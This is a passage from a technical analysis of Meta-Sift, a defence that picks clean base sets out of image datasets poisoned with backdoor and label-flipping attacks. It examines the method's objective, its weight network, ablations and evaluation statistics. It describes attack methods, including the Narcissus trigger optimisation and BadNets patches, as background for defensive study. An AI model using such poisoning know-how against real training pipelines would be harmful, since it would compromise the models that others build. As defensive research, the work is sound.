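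Bao and Barzilay also point out that their method can score well by moving every mislabelled example into the held-out split, so it also detects label noise. The same objective therefore finds false labels in one dataset and polar bears on grass in another. A high cross-split loss shows that an example conflicts with what a model learns from the majority, but not why.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the labels alone. Models trained on the result tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. The altered pictures are at least roughly plausible, and cats in hats could have been in the data anyway. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need to poison the data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary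 ImageNet model towards the class "tennis ball". They conclude that no method can separate triggers from natural features without some assumption about the data or the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training data. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's. But features of rare clean data can also be strong in this sense. Their own example is a rare dog breed, since one extra picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Meta-Sift instead assumes that poisoned data disagrees with a clean majority, and both methods can mistake rare clean data for poison.

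Rare examples also make it harder to choose ε. Setting it to the exact share of poison solved the problem with the four groups, but then only as many points can be held out as are poisoned. Two polar bears on grass would score 4.16, the same as two flipped labels, so the objective can be just as high when the bears are held out and the flipped labels stay in the training split. The defender therefore needs to set ε somewhat above the share of poison to leave room for rare clean examples, but setting it too high again allows splits that train on poison.

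### Poison with a low loss on a clean model

For a sifter, an honest example in the held-out split matters much less than a poisoned example with a low loss. Narcissus images may well be of this kind. Zeng and colleagues compute the trigger δ by solving

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} L(f(x + \delta), t)$$

In this formula, *t* is the target class, $D_t$ is the attacker's collection of images from it, and *f* is a substitute model that the attacker trains. The set Δ limits the pattern, usually so that no pixel changes by more than 16/255 of its range. The attacker minimises the loss that should be high according to the cross-split argument. The substitute model should therefore classify a picture of a dog as a dog more confidently with the pattern than without it. The pattern also works on models with other architectures and training data, so the defender's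 clean model would probably have a low loss on images with the pattern too.

In the bilevel problem, such an image adds almost nothing to the total when it is held out. In the training split it fills one of the required places, so a difficult clean image can be held out instead. The exact solution might therefore include most of the Narcissus images. The cats with hats raise a similar worry, because a model trained on cats would probably recognise most of them. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly point out that a suitably built clean-label attack can violate the incompatibility assumption in Jin and colleagues' method and go undetected.

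And yet Meta-Sift kept Narcissus images out of its base sets on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues also tested low-loss poison deliberately. For each poisoned image *x* with label *y*, they computed a noise pattern that minimised the loss of a network $f_{\text{cln}}$ trained on clean data:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L(f_{\text{cln}}(x + \delta), y)$$

The average loss on the poisoned images fell from 5.135 to 0.0015. According to the cross-split argument, these images should now be mistaken for clean ones, and Meta-Sift did give them higher weights than before. But none of the 1,000 images with the highest weights were poisoned.

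This result means little for two of the three attacks, because the noise had largely destroyed them. The success rate of Narcissus dropped from 100% to 5.78%, and that of targeted label flipping from 27.56% to 6.35%. The result is more informative for BadNets, whose success rate was still 88.92%. Meta-Sift left out the BadNets images even though the clean network had almost no loss on them.

So high loss on a clean model can't be the whole explanation, at least not for that model. The noise was fitted to one trained network, and it may have worked less well on the networks inside Meta-Sift, which also assess randomly distorted copies of each image. Meta-Sift also selects only 100 images per class, so a poisoned dog image has to outrank thousands of clean ones to be selected. Zeng and colleagues also give this second reason, and add that any attack shifts the data away from the clean distribution.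 But a shift doesn't necessarily raise the loss, and Narcissus shifts its images in a direction that should lower it.

### The cost of leaving out clean data

A sifter that discards rare clean images, such as polar bears on grass, along with the poison can still produce a usable base set, since the set needs so few images. A base set of only typical images may weaken some defences. For example, a detector trained on it to recognise clean data could flag rare clean images as poison, though this is a less serious failure than a working backdoor.

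Someone who wants to train a model on the selected data is in a worse position, because rare examples contain information that typical ones don't. In one of Bao and Barzilay's experiments, the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, but only 41.1% on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. When they used their splits to define groups and trained the model to do well on the worst group, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 83.3%, while the average fell to 87.2%. The examples their method had held out were the ones the ordinary model most needed to learn from, so a defender who deleted them as suspected poison would lower accuracy on the worst combination even further.

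Khaddaj and colleagues make the same point about defences that rely only on common features, noting that many of the features a model needs to generalise occur in just a few examples. Zeng and colleagues estimate that Meta-Sift can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, and acknowledge that a model trained on so little data would perform poorly. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes a defence that keeps dividing the data during training, and states that two earlier defences do not select hard clean examples.

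## How Meta-Sift makes the search affordable

Scoring every split of CIFAR-10 exactly is infeasible because each split requires training a new network. Training a good network on the whole dataset took Zeng and colleagues 5,411 seconds, about an hour and a half, on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, even a hundred splits, each with at least half the data in training, would take roughly three to six days. Meta-Sift finishes in about 500 seconds because it never scores a complete split. It starts with every example in training and stops after a few hundred small adjustments.

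### Fractional membership

Let $v_i$ be 1 if example *i* is in the training split and 0 if it is in the held-out split, and write $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss $L(\theta, z_i)$. The splitting problem then becomes:

$$\max_{v} \; \sum_i (1 - v_i)\, L_i(\theta_v)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta_v = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

This is the same problem as before in different notation, with the two size constraints now applying to sums of the $v_i$. Zeng and colleagues then let $v_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. An image with a weight of 0.9 counts for nine tenths in the training loss and one tenth in the held-out loss. Because the objective now varies smoothly with the weights, its gradient gives the direction in which to move all of them at once, which avoids trying splits one by one.

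Zeng and colleagues describe $v_i$ as the likelihood that an example belongs in the training split, but nothing in the formula makes it a real probability, and only the ranking matters in the end. The relaxation also weakens the separation between training and test data, since an image with any weight above zero still trains the model that is supposed to be tested on it.

### A network that turns losses into weights

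CIFAR-10 would need 50,000 separate weights. Each image appears in only one batch per pass through the data, so its weight would get one update per pass. Meta-Sift computes the weights with a small network instead:

$$v_i = s(L_i(\theta); \psi)$$

The weight network *s* takes one input, the example's loss, and has one hidden layer of 100 nodes. A final sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, keeps the output between 0 and 1. With the usual bias terms, ψ has 301 parameters. Every batch updates all of them, and an update based on one image also changes the weight given to other images with a similar loss.

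The drawback is that two images with the same loss always get the same weight, so the weight network can't separate a cat labelled "dog" from an oddly posed dog if both have a loss of 3.

This restriction still allows some bad splits. In the earlier example with four groups of eight points, the best-scoring split trained on the poison in two of the groups. All its training points have a loss of at most 0.29 and all its held-out points a loss of at least 1.39, so a network that switches from 1 to 0 between those values reproduces the split. But a search that begins with all 32 points in training starts from the same two losses in every group, 0.36 for clean points and 1.20 for flipped ones. A function of the loss alone can't treat identical groups differently, so the search can't reach that split from there. Real data is never so symmetrical, but the example shows how the starting point can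 keep a sifter from reaching a bad split that scores best on its objective.

The weight network comes from Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, the method that appeared earlier as MW-Net. Shu and colleagues wanted to train a good classifier on bad data, and they had a small trusted set *T* to steer by. For their label-noise tests on CIFAR-10, it contained 1,000 clean images. Their inner problem is the weighted training loss above, and their outer problem is:

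$$\min_{\psi} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} L_j(\theta_\psi)$$

Here $\theta_\psi$ is the classifier trained with the weights that ψ produces. According to *Improving Generalization via Meta Learning on Hard Samples* (2024), learned reweighting methods generally follow this pattern, with a weighted loss on the training data and an unweighted loss on separate validation data.

The shape of the weight function depends on the trusted set. When Shu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 false labels, the learned weight fell as the loss rose. When they made some classes much rarer than others, the weight rose with the loss, because examples from rare classes tend to have high losses and need more emphasis. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with labels taken from the sellers' text, the weight first rose and then fell as the loss increased.

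A defender who needs a sifter has no trusted set. Zeng and colleagues therefore compute the outer loss on the untrusted data itself and maximise it:

$$\max_{\psi} \; \sum_i \bigl(1 - s(L_i(\theta_\psi); \psi)\bigr)\, L_i(\theta_\psi)$$

Meta-Sift looks for a weighting that makes the classifier do badly on the data it excludes, whereas MW-Net looks for one that makes the classifier do well on images known to be clean. Meta-Sift has no such images to show whether the weight network is favoring clean or poisoned data, so it relies on the assumption that clean data is in the majority and has a low loss.

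*Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) also works without trusted data. It uses a statistical mixture model to divide the training data into a pseudo-clean and a pseudo-noisy part, and uses the pseudo-clean part as the validation set. This works well against false labels, but Zeng and colleagues found that it needed seven times as much additional GPU computation as the version with a clean set, partly because it trains two networks side by side.

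### One trial step instead of full training

The formula still contains $\theta_\psi$, a fully trained classifier for each setting of the weight network. Like MW-Net, Meta-Sift replaces the full training with a single gradient step on a batch of *n* examples:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j} s_j \, \nabla L_j(\theta)$$

The number α is the learning rate and $s_j$ is short for $s(L_j(\theta); \psi)$. Because the weights enter the step, θ′ depends on ψ, and one can ask how the outer objective would change if ψ changed a little. On the batch, that objective is

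$$J(\psi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (1 - s'_i)\, L_i(\theta')$$

where $s'_i$ is the weight computed from the loss after the trial step. The product rule gives its gradient, the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ -L_i(\theta') \frac{\partial s'_i}{\partial \psi} + (1 - s'_i) \frac{\partial L_i(\theta')}{\partial \psi} \right]$$

(This treats the loss that goes into the weight network as a fixed number. Otherwise there is one more term.) The left-hand term inside the brackets is the direct part, which covers the shift of an example from one side of the split to the other. The right-hand term is the indirect part, which covers the effect of the weights on the classifier. The chain rule turns it into something computable. Since ψ affects θ′ only through the weights $s_j$ in the trial step,

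$$\frac{\partial L_i(\theta')}{\partial \psi} = -\frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_j G_{ij} \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \psi}, \qquad G_{ij} = \nabla L_i(\theta')^\top \nabla L_j(\theta)$$

The number $G_{ij}$ is positive if a training step on example *j* also lowers the loss on example *i*, and negative if the step raises it.

To illustrate the direct part, consider a batch of two images with losses of 0.2 and 2.0, both with a weight of 0.90. If each weight could change independently, a step of size 0.1 up the gradient would lower them by 0.01 and 0.10, to 0.89 and 0.80. The high-loss image's weight falls ten times as much because its loss is ten times as large.

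In the weight network, the two images share parameters, so the gap between their weights grows more slowly. Suppose the network is just $s(\ell) = \sigma(b + c\ell)$, where ℓ is the loss, with *b* = 2.2 and *c* = 0, which again gives both images a weight of 0.90. One step of size 1 on the direct part lowers the weights to about 0.887 and 0.850. The high-loss image now loses about four times as much weight as the other, because the change in *b* lowers both weights.

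Both weights fall in either version. Losses are never negative, so the direct part can only lower the weights. If it continued, it would move the whole dataset to the held-out side.

The indirect part depends on which images already have low weights. Once most stickered stop signs have low weights, they make up most of the held-out loss. Training on another stickered sign would lower that loss, while training on a clean stop sign would raise it, so ascent reduces the stickered sign's weight and increases the clean sign's. A sifter needs this behaviour. MW-Net does the reverse, giving an image more weight if its gradient agrees with those of the trusted images.

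At the start, however, every image has about the same weight, and the held-out side is mostly clean too. A typical clean image probably helps the model predict the rest of the data more than a poisoned one does. The indirect part would therefore lower the weights of clean images at first, so the direct part has to start separating them from the poisoned ones.

Most of the push on an image may well be direct. With α at 0.1 and all weights at 0.90, the indirect push on an image is 0.01 times the average of its $G_{ij}$. That average would have to reach 200 to match the direct push on an image with a loss of 2.0. If the average stays far below 200, Meta-Sift comes close to the much simpler rule of training briefly and preferring the images with the lowest loss. The paper's ablations, in which Zeng and colleagues remove or vary one component at a time, don't include this rule. They test early-loss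 scanning, but that filter keeps the images with the highest loss. So it is unclear how much the bilevel optimization adds.

### A wrong sign in the published update

Zeng and colleagues state the outer problem as a maximisation, but the update that they print moves ψ in the opposite direction:

$$\hat\psi = \psi - \beta\, \nabla_\psi J$$

With learning rate β and a minus sign, this is a descent step, which reduces *J*. In the two-image example, the weights would rise instead of fall, and the image with a loss of 2.0 would gain the most. The top-weighted images would tend to be those with the highest losses. The results of early-loss scanning show that this would be a very poor selection when a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10 are random.

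Meta-Sift picked no false labels in that test, so the experiments almost certainly used ascent. The most likely explanation is a sign error in the printed formula. Optimisers in standard software minimise by default, so a programmer who wants to maximise *J* normally passes them −*J*, which makes the minus sign correct. An implementation that uses the objective as stated in the paper needs a plus sign.

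### Leaving out most of the layers

The indirect part is slow because the program has to trace the effect of the weights back through the classifier. Xu and colleagues found that this backward pass took more than 80% of MW-Net's total time. Training MW-Net on about 50,000 web images could take four days on four V100 graphics cards.

Their remedy, FaMUS, uses the fact that $G_{ij}$ is a dot product over all parameters of the network and therefore a sum over its layers:

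$$G_{ij} = \sum_{l} r_l \, \nabla_{l} L_i(\theta')^\top \nabla_{l} L_j(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_l$ is the gradient for the parameters of layer *l*. The formula is exact when every $r_l$ is 1, but FaMUS sets most of them to 0. For each layer, a very small network called a gradient sampler takes the layer's average gradient as input and outputs 1 or 0. A penalty of $(\sum_l r_l - K)^2$ in the training loss keeps the number of active layers near *K*, which Xu and colleagues set to 4.

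They compared several ways of choosing layers on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, after making 60% of the labels random. A block here is a group of two convolutional layers with their normalisation layers.

| Layers in the hypergradient | Time per training step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 933 ms | 61.7% |
| One early block (4th of 12) | 718 ms | 60.8% |
| Last block | 326 ms | 61.4% |
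| 16 layers at random | 899 ms | 62.1% |
| Learned samplers, about 4 layers | 284 ms | 62.9% |

The time depends far more on the position of the layers than on their number. A backward pass runs from the output towards the input, so it must go through all the later layers to reach an early one. Sixteen random layers nearly always include an early one, so using them saves almost no time.

It is less clear why accuracy improves when most of the gradient is missing. Xu and colleagues found that the reduced gradient varied less from step to step, and they suggest that the samplers pick the most informative layers. The samplers add only 1.5 percentage points over using just the last block on this test, and most of the speed comes from using layers near the output.

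Zeng and colleagues apply this restriction by having their samplers choose only among the last few layers of the classifier. In a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 main layers, the default is the last 15 groups of parameters, which make up the final residual block. The restriction affects only the indirect part of the hypergradient, because the direct part needs no backward pass through the classifier. If the direct part does dominate, the approximation should lose little precision.

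### Two passes through the data

Training a sifter takes two epochs, or full passes through the data. The classifier spends the warm-up epoch in ordinary training, with every example at full weight. In the second epoch, the program performs four operations on each batch:

1. It computes the trial step from θ to θ′ with the current weights.
2. It updates the gradient samplers and lets them choose layers.
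3. It computes the hypergradient through those layers and updates ψ.
4. It returns to the original θ and takes a real training step with weights from the updated ψ.

With batches of 128 images, one pass through CIFAR-10 provides 391 such rounds. MW-Net trained for 40 or 60 epochs in its label-noise tests and drew two batches per round, one from the training data and one from the trusted set. Meta-Sift uses a single batch for both, so it takes the classifier's trial step and then measures the held-out loss on the same images.

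Stopping early also replaces the size constraint, so ε doesn't appear in the finished algorithm and the defender doesn't have to guess the share of poison. Zeng and colleagues instead rely on the weights starting high and most of them not having time to fall far. But how far the weights fall now depends on the learning rates and the length of the warm-up, which are harder to interpret than ε.

Zeng and colleagues write that the warm-up helps the weight network give weights close to 1, but in their pseudocode it changes only the classifier and leaves ψ unchanged. A sigmoid network with ordinary random starting values tends to return something nearer 0.5. The claim that most examples begin firmly in the training split therefore depends on a step missing from the pseudocode, though the final ranking may not suffer.

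Shu and colleagues proved that MW-Net converges. Under smoothness assumptions, the squared gradient of its trusted-set loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over *T* steps. This result doesn't help Meta-Sift, because without the size constraint Meta-Sift has to stop long before it converges.

Another consequence of the short schedule is that no sifter contains a model trained only on clean data. Its classifier has trained once on every poisoned image at full weight, and a second time at a somewhat lower weight. The high cross-split loss that motivates the method must therefore come from a classifier that has trained on the poisoned images but not yet fitted them. This is plausible for false labels, since networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. It is more surprising for BadNets, because early-loss scanning relies on models learning triggers quickly.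 The distortions that Meta-Sift applies after training probably help a great deal here.

### Averaging over sifters and distorted images

A single sifter depends on the random order of the batches. Zeng and colleagues therefore train *m* of them independently, normally five. They also make *m* copies of the dataset and distort every image in each copy at random, by cropping, rotating, mirroring and blurring it. Sifter *k* sees only copy *k*, and the final score of an image is its average weight:

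$$\bar v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} s\bigl(L(\theta_k, (T_k(x_i), y_i)); \psi_k\bigr)$$

In this formula, $\theta_k$ and $\psi_k$ belong to sifter *k*, and $T_k$ is the random distortion it receives. Within each class, the defender keeps the images with the highest averages. Choosing class by class enforces the balance that was a constraint in the original problem.

Meta-Sift distorts images because this usually leaves a classifier's prediction on a clean image unchanged but may disable a trigger. For example, a classifier will usually still label a dog correctly after the image shifts four pixels to the left. If the crop cuts off the sticker on a poisoned stop sign, or the blur smears it, the image may look like an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label.

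In the ablations, Zeng and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a 5% ratio, with "dog" as the target class. They recorded the largest base set that contained no poison and had equal numbers of images from all ten classes.

| Setting | Largest fully clean subset |
|---|---|
| 1 sifter | 1,550 |
| 3 sifters | 2,740 |
| 5 sifters | 5,170 |
| 10 sifters | 5,330 |
| No distortion | 280 |
| Vertical flip only | 150 |
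| Horizontal flip only | 1,780 |
| Crop only | 3,330 |
| Crop and blur | 4,990 |

Going from one sifter to five more than triples the size of the clean subset, while going from five to ten adds only 3%. Independent errors would shrink in roughly this way, since averaging five of them cuts their standard deviation by 55% and averaging ten cuts it by 68%. But each new sifter also adds a new distorted copy of the data, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from more training runs and how much from more views of each image.

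Meta-Sift would have needed distortion to supply the usual base set of 1,000 in this test, and with it even one sifter would have been enough. Horizontal flips help, possibly because a mirrored dog still looks natural but its patch has moved to the other side. Vertical flips alone do worse than no distortion, perhaps because an upside-down dog looks strange to a classifier with or without a patch.

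Each of these figures depends on a single image. Since only the dogs contain poison, a subset of 5,170 means that the highest-ranked poisoned dog came just after 517 clean ones. One poisoned image ranked high by chance could have changed the result considerably, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how much these numbers vary. The difference between 5,170 and 5,330 therefore means little, though the difference between 280 and 5,170 surely matters.

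Testing on BadNets also makes the distortions look more effective than they are. Its trigger is a small patch that a crop or a flip can remove or shift, but cropping or flipping an image doesn't correct a false label. The ablations would have to include flipped labels or Narcissus to show how much distortion matters in general.

The distortions do not explain all of Meta-Sift's advantage over older filters. With the same poison, the five filters from the earlier comparison produced clean subsets of 60 to 120 images without distortion and 20 to 150 with it. Distortion improved the results of two filters and worsened those of the other three. Even without distortion, Meta-Sift's 280 images are nearly twice the best of these results.

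### Running time and memory

Zeng and colleagues report the running time of every filter on each dataset. For filters that need a fully trained network, the times below include the time to train it. The ImageNet column covers a subset of ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class mean | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Early-loss scanning | 210 s | 110 s | 140 s | 240 s |
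| Spectral filtering | 5,426 s | 495 s | 2,115 s | 7,215 s |
| Distance to inverted class mean | 5,711 s | 780 s | 2,400 s | 7,500 s |
| Self-influence | 25,243 s | 17,912 s | 23,145 s | not run |
| Meta-Sift, 5 sifters | 500 s | 400 s | 400 s | 600 s |

Self-influence takes 50 times as long as Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10, which fits the claim in the paper's conclusion that Meta-Sift is orders of magnitude faster than existing automated methods. The gap is smaller for spectral filtering, which takes 11 times as long on CIFAR-10 and only about a quarter longer on traffic signs. Two of the filters are faster than Meta-Sift on every dataset, but much less precise.

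The comparison also depends on whether the defender already has a trained network. A defender who wants to clean up a finished model does, and spectral filtering then takes only another 15 seconds. Self-influence would still take 19,832 seconds on CIFAR-10. Meta-Sift's sifters are independent, so five graphics cards could cut its time from 500 seconds to about 100.

The full ImageNet dataset is harder to sift because its 1,000 classes require a larger classifier, and Zeng and colleagues judged that a direct run would take too much computation. They propose dividing the dataset into subsets and sifting each one separately, which they tested on three random subsets of ten classes each. If the other 97 took equally long, sifting all of ImageNet would take 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours.

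Zeng and colleagues name memory as a limitation, because the method uses several sifters and several distorted copies of the data. They don't say how much memory it needs, but their published instructions list a graphics card with 48 gigabytes as the minimum hardware. The copies can take up a lot of memory when the images are large. PubFig has 12,454 images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up about 7.5 gigabytes, and five copies take up more than 37. Five copies of CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, take up only about 3 gigabytes.

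Much of this overhead looks avoidable. The final score is a plain average, so a program could train one sifter, distort the images batch by batch, add the weights to a running total and delete everything else before starting the next sifter. The sifters could no longer run in parallel, but the total computation would stay the same.

### Tuning against a known attack

A new dataset needs new settings, and the defender can't check them against the real poison. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding poison whose location the defender knows. The defender applies the Narcissus attack to the dataset at a poison ratio of 10%, on top of any poison already there, and runs Meta-Sift on the result. If the selection includes any of the added images, the defender changes the settings and tries again. Once it includes none of them, which means an NCR of 0% for the added poison, the same settings should work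 on the original dataset.

They also describe how to set the main parameters:

- The warm-up should stop well before the classifier is fully trained. On GTSRB, that means an accuracy of around 50%, when a finished model would exceed 90%.
- Small batches update the model more often and may improve the selection on low-resolution images.
- The learning rate of the weight network should be as small as possible for large datasets, to prevent overfitting. A large dataset also means more updates per epoch, and so more time for the weights to fall.
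- Deeper classifiers call for more layers in the hypergradient.
- Five sifters are a good start, and more of them improve the selection at the price of time and memory.

Passing this test by luck is very unlikely. If a tenth of a class is poisoned, 100 images chosen from it at random will all be clean about once in 38,000 tries. An NCR of 0% is therefore good evidence that the settings work against Narcissus, even if it took a few dozen attempts to get.

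This test is weaker evidence about the attack the defender is actually worried about. Zeng and colleagues chose Narcissus because it was the stealthiest effective attack they had found, and they assume that settings that defeat it will also defeat easier attacks. The uneven results of the older filters give reason to doubt this. The NCR in this test also counts the original poison as clean, because the defender doesn't know where it is, so a selection full of that poison could still get a perfect score.

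A more careful defender could repeat the test with flipped labels and with a patch, which are both easy to add, and keep only settings that pass all three tests. Each attempt requires another full run of Meta-Sift, which takes about 400 seconds on traffic signs, and Narcissus needs a substitute model before the first attempt.

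## What Meta-Sift's own tests show

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues, who designed Meta-Sift, published tests of it on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, PubFig and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Whenever less than half of the data was poisoned, the 1,000 images that the full method selected contained no poison. Others have since run it under different conditions, for example with pretrained networks in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025).

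### The attacks and the datasets

The tests covered twelve attacks, mostly with the poison ratios from the original attack papers.

| What the attacker changes | Attacks | Poison ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Targeted flipping | 16.67% of the target class |
| Labels | Random flipping | 20% of the dataset |
| Features | Label-consistent, Narcissus, Poison Frogs | 10% of the target class |
| Both, one target class | BadNets, Smooth, IAB, Blended | 33% of the target class |
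| Both, all classes | BadNets, Smooth, Blended | 20% of the dataset |

Smooth uses a trigger made of gradual changes in brightness, and IAB, the input-aware backdoor, computes a separate trigger for each image. In the last row, the attacker spreads the false labels over all classes instead of aiming at one.

Zeng and colleagues tested all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eleven on GTSRB, and nine on PubFig and each ImageNet subset. They left out the Smooth attacks on PubFig and ImageNet because the original Smooth paper didn't include tests on those datasets. They also left out attacks with a success rate below 50%, such as the label-consistent attack on GTSRB, which succeeded on only 6.41% of triggered traffic signs. This rule is sensible because poison that doesn't work poses little threat. However, they kept targeted label flipping on CIFAR-10 in the comparison, even though its success rate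 was 27.56%.

This makes 59 combinations of attack and dataset. Zeng and colleagues ran Meta-Sift three times on each, with different random seeds, and selected 1,000 images each time. The NCR was 0% in all 177 runs. None of the five older filters did nearly as well overall, although some selected no poison under at least one attack.

### How much a perfect score proves

Zeng and colleagues report 100% precision under a wide range of threats, but most of the selected images do not test this. When an attack on CIFAR-10 targets only the dogs, the other nine classes contain no poisoned images, so only 100 of the 1,000 selected images could have been poisoned. Three runs therefore test 300 images.

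Luck can't explain the result. If a tenth of the dogs are poisoned, 300 random picks will practically never all be clean. But 300 clean picks don't show that the true error rate is zero. If each selected dog had a probability *p* of being poisoned, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no poison in 300 picks would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This falls to 5% at *p* = 0.01, so a test of this size can't rule out error rates up to about 1% in the attacked class.

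Whether 1% matters depends on the defence. At that rate, a base set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them dogs, would contain one poisoned dog image on average, and I-BAU broke down at eight poisoned images in 1,000. A single poisoned image can disable the frequency detector. Its base set has only 100 images, ten of them dogs, so about one base set in ten would contain a poisoned dog image.

The traffic signs provide even fewer picks. Zeng and colleagues select signs in proportion to class size. Most of the older filters' scores against the clean-label attacks on GTSRB are whole multiples of 1/53 before normalisation, which implies that only 53 of the 1,000 signs came from the attacked class, "keep right". Three runs give 159 picks and an upper limit of about 1.9%. For attacks that poison all classes, every selected image counts, so 3,000 clean picks lower the limit to 0.1%.

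These limits are probably too optimistic because the picks are not independent. Three runs on the same dataset are likely to select many of the same images. Errors may also come in clusters, since a sifter that mistakes one triggered dog for a typical dog may well make the same mistake with many others. One could therefore count runs instead of images. Three clean runs against one attack are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% per run. Pooling all 177 runs reduces this to 1.7%, but only if the attacks are about equally hard and a new attack would be no harder.

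The ranking gives better evidence than the counts. In the ablation with BadNets, 517 clean dog images ranked above the first poisoned one, so the cut-off at 100 came well before any poison. Such margins would make the perfect scores much more convincing, but Zeng and colleagues report them for only a few of the attacks.

If Zeng and colleagues tuned Meta-Sift's settings on added Narcissus poison, as they advise users to do, they would have kept tuning until it scored perfectly against Narcissus, so that score would not be independent evidence that the method works. The scores against the other attacks would still be independent evidence, unless they tuned the settings on those attacks too.

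Outside evaluators have checked part of the work. secartifacts' *Evaluation Results*, which lists software checks for papers at the 2023 symposium, shows that Meta-Sift earned all three badges: Artifact Available, Artifact Functional and Results Reproduced. Only 96 of the symposium's 442 papers earned Results Reproduced. According to secartifacts, the evaluators worked with material from the papers' authors and could discuss problems with them. Zeng and colleagues supplied code for three attacks on GTSRB: targeted label flipping, Narcissus and BadNets. The Results Reproduced badge therefore supports three of the 59 combinations. The code also fixes the random seed at 0 by default, so a rerun mostly repeats the same run and adds little evidence about how often other runs would fail.

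### How purity falls as the selection grows

Meta-Sift ranks every image in a class, so a defender can ask for more than 1,000 in total. Each additional image has a lower weight than the ones before it, and at some point the weights of poisoned and clean images overlap. Zeng and colleagues looked for this point on GTSRB with three attacks.

With targeted label flipping, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean signs, a tenth of the dataset. With BadNets, it separated clean and poisoned signs almost perfectly. It did worst against Narcissus, where precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 signs, or 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues say it did well on false labels because signs of one class look much alike and differ clearly from those of other classes, so a wrong label stands out. Narcissus leaves the labels correct, so its poisoned signs don't stand out in this way.

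Zeng and colleagues consider a 5% selection safe across attacks and datasets, which matches the Narcissus result. It rests on few images, because a selection of 2,000 signs includes only about 106 from the attacked class. They describe the precision at this size as high, so the selection may still contain some poison. A defender using a fragile method such as the frequency detector would do better to stay well below 5%.

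Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or 250 per class, whereas a classifier normally trains on 5,000 per class. Five per cent of GTSRB averages about 45 images per class. This is enough for a base set but not for training a good classifier, especially as the highly weighted images tend to be ones that are already easy for a briefly trained network. Zeng and colleagues leave training directly on the selected data to future work.

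The same ranking can also produce a larger dataset if only the lowest-ranked images are discarded. *SAGE* tested this on CIFAR-10 with three clean-label attacks, each aimed at a single test image and run at three strengths. Every dataset contained 500 poisoned images, and the filter removed the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest. Removing 1,000 images at random would have caught about 10 of the 500. Meta-Sift caught between 24 and 105 on average, depending on the attack, so at least 79% of the poison stayed in the training data.

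Removing this much still weakened some attacks considerably, in one case cutting the success rate from 100% without a defence to 25%. Average accuracy in that case fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, even though the filter removed only 2% of the data. Another defence in the same test removed over 9,000 images without lowering accuracy. Meta-Sift may therefore give some of its lowest weights to unusual clean images that a model needs. On Tiny-ImageNet the filter caught 3.3 of 250 poisoned images, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

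The test in *SAGE* doesn't contradict the perfect scores, because it doesn't measure the purity of the top 1,000. Most of these poisoned images apparently rank in the middle, too low to enter a small base set and too high for a filter to remove. Meta-Sift may therefore be good at finding clean images but not poisoned ones.

### Defences with a sifted base set

Zeng and colleagues then tested defences that need a base set of clean images. They ran each defence with three base sets: one known to be clean, one drawn at random from the poisoned data, and one selected by Meta-Sift. The ranges below cover five triggers for each defence except MNTD, which they tested with two.

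| Defence | Measure | Clean | Random | Sifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | poisons caught (higher is better) | 89.27–100% | 0.23–53.42% | 88.54–100% |
| MNTD | AUC (higher is better) | 99.20–99.85% | 47.34–49.83% | 99.50–99.92% |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR (lower is better) | 16.33–19.21% | 59.06–71.34% | 14.98–17.56% |
| I-BAU | ASR (lower is better) | 5.30–18.82% | 93.29–98.78% | 4.50–10.65% |

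I-BAU benefited most from Meta-Sift. Against BadNets on traffic signs, its ASR was 12.58% with a clean base set and 10.65% with a sifted one, but 96.55% with a random one, so it needed Meta-Sift or some other source of clean data to work. MW-Net and FaMUS, which train a classifier despite false labels, also did about as well with sifted images as with clean ones.

The sifted sets often gave slightly better results than clean sets drawn at random. For Neural Cleanse, the ASR was lower with all five triggers, by 1.5 percentage points on average. For I-BAU, it was lower with four of the five, and averaged 6.7% with the sifted sets compared with 11.4% with the random ones.

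Zeng and colleagues suspect the reason is the type of image Meta-Sift selects. The selected images kept a high weight under random cropping, rotation and blurring, so they are probably clear examples of their class that a small change won't easily push into another class. Both backdoor-removal methods search for a change that pushes clean images into another class. If the base set contains images that switch class easily, the search may settle on a pattern that has little to do with the attacker's trigger. With more stable images, only something close to the real trigger would be strong enough to switch them.

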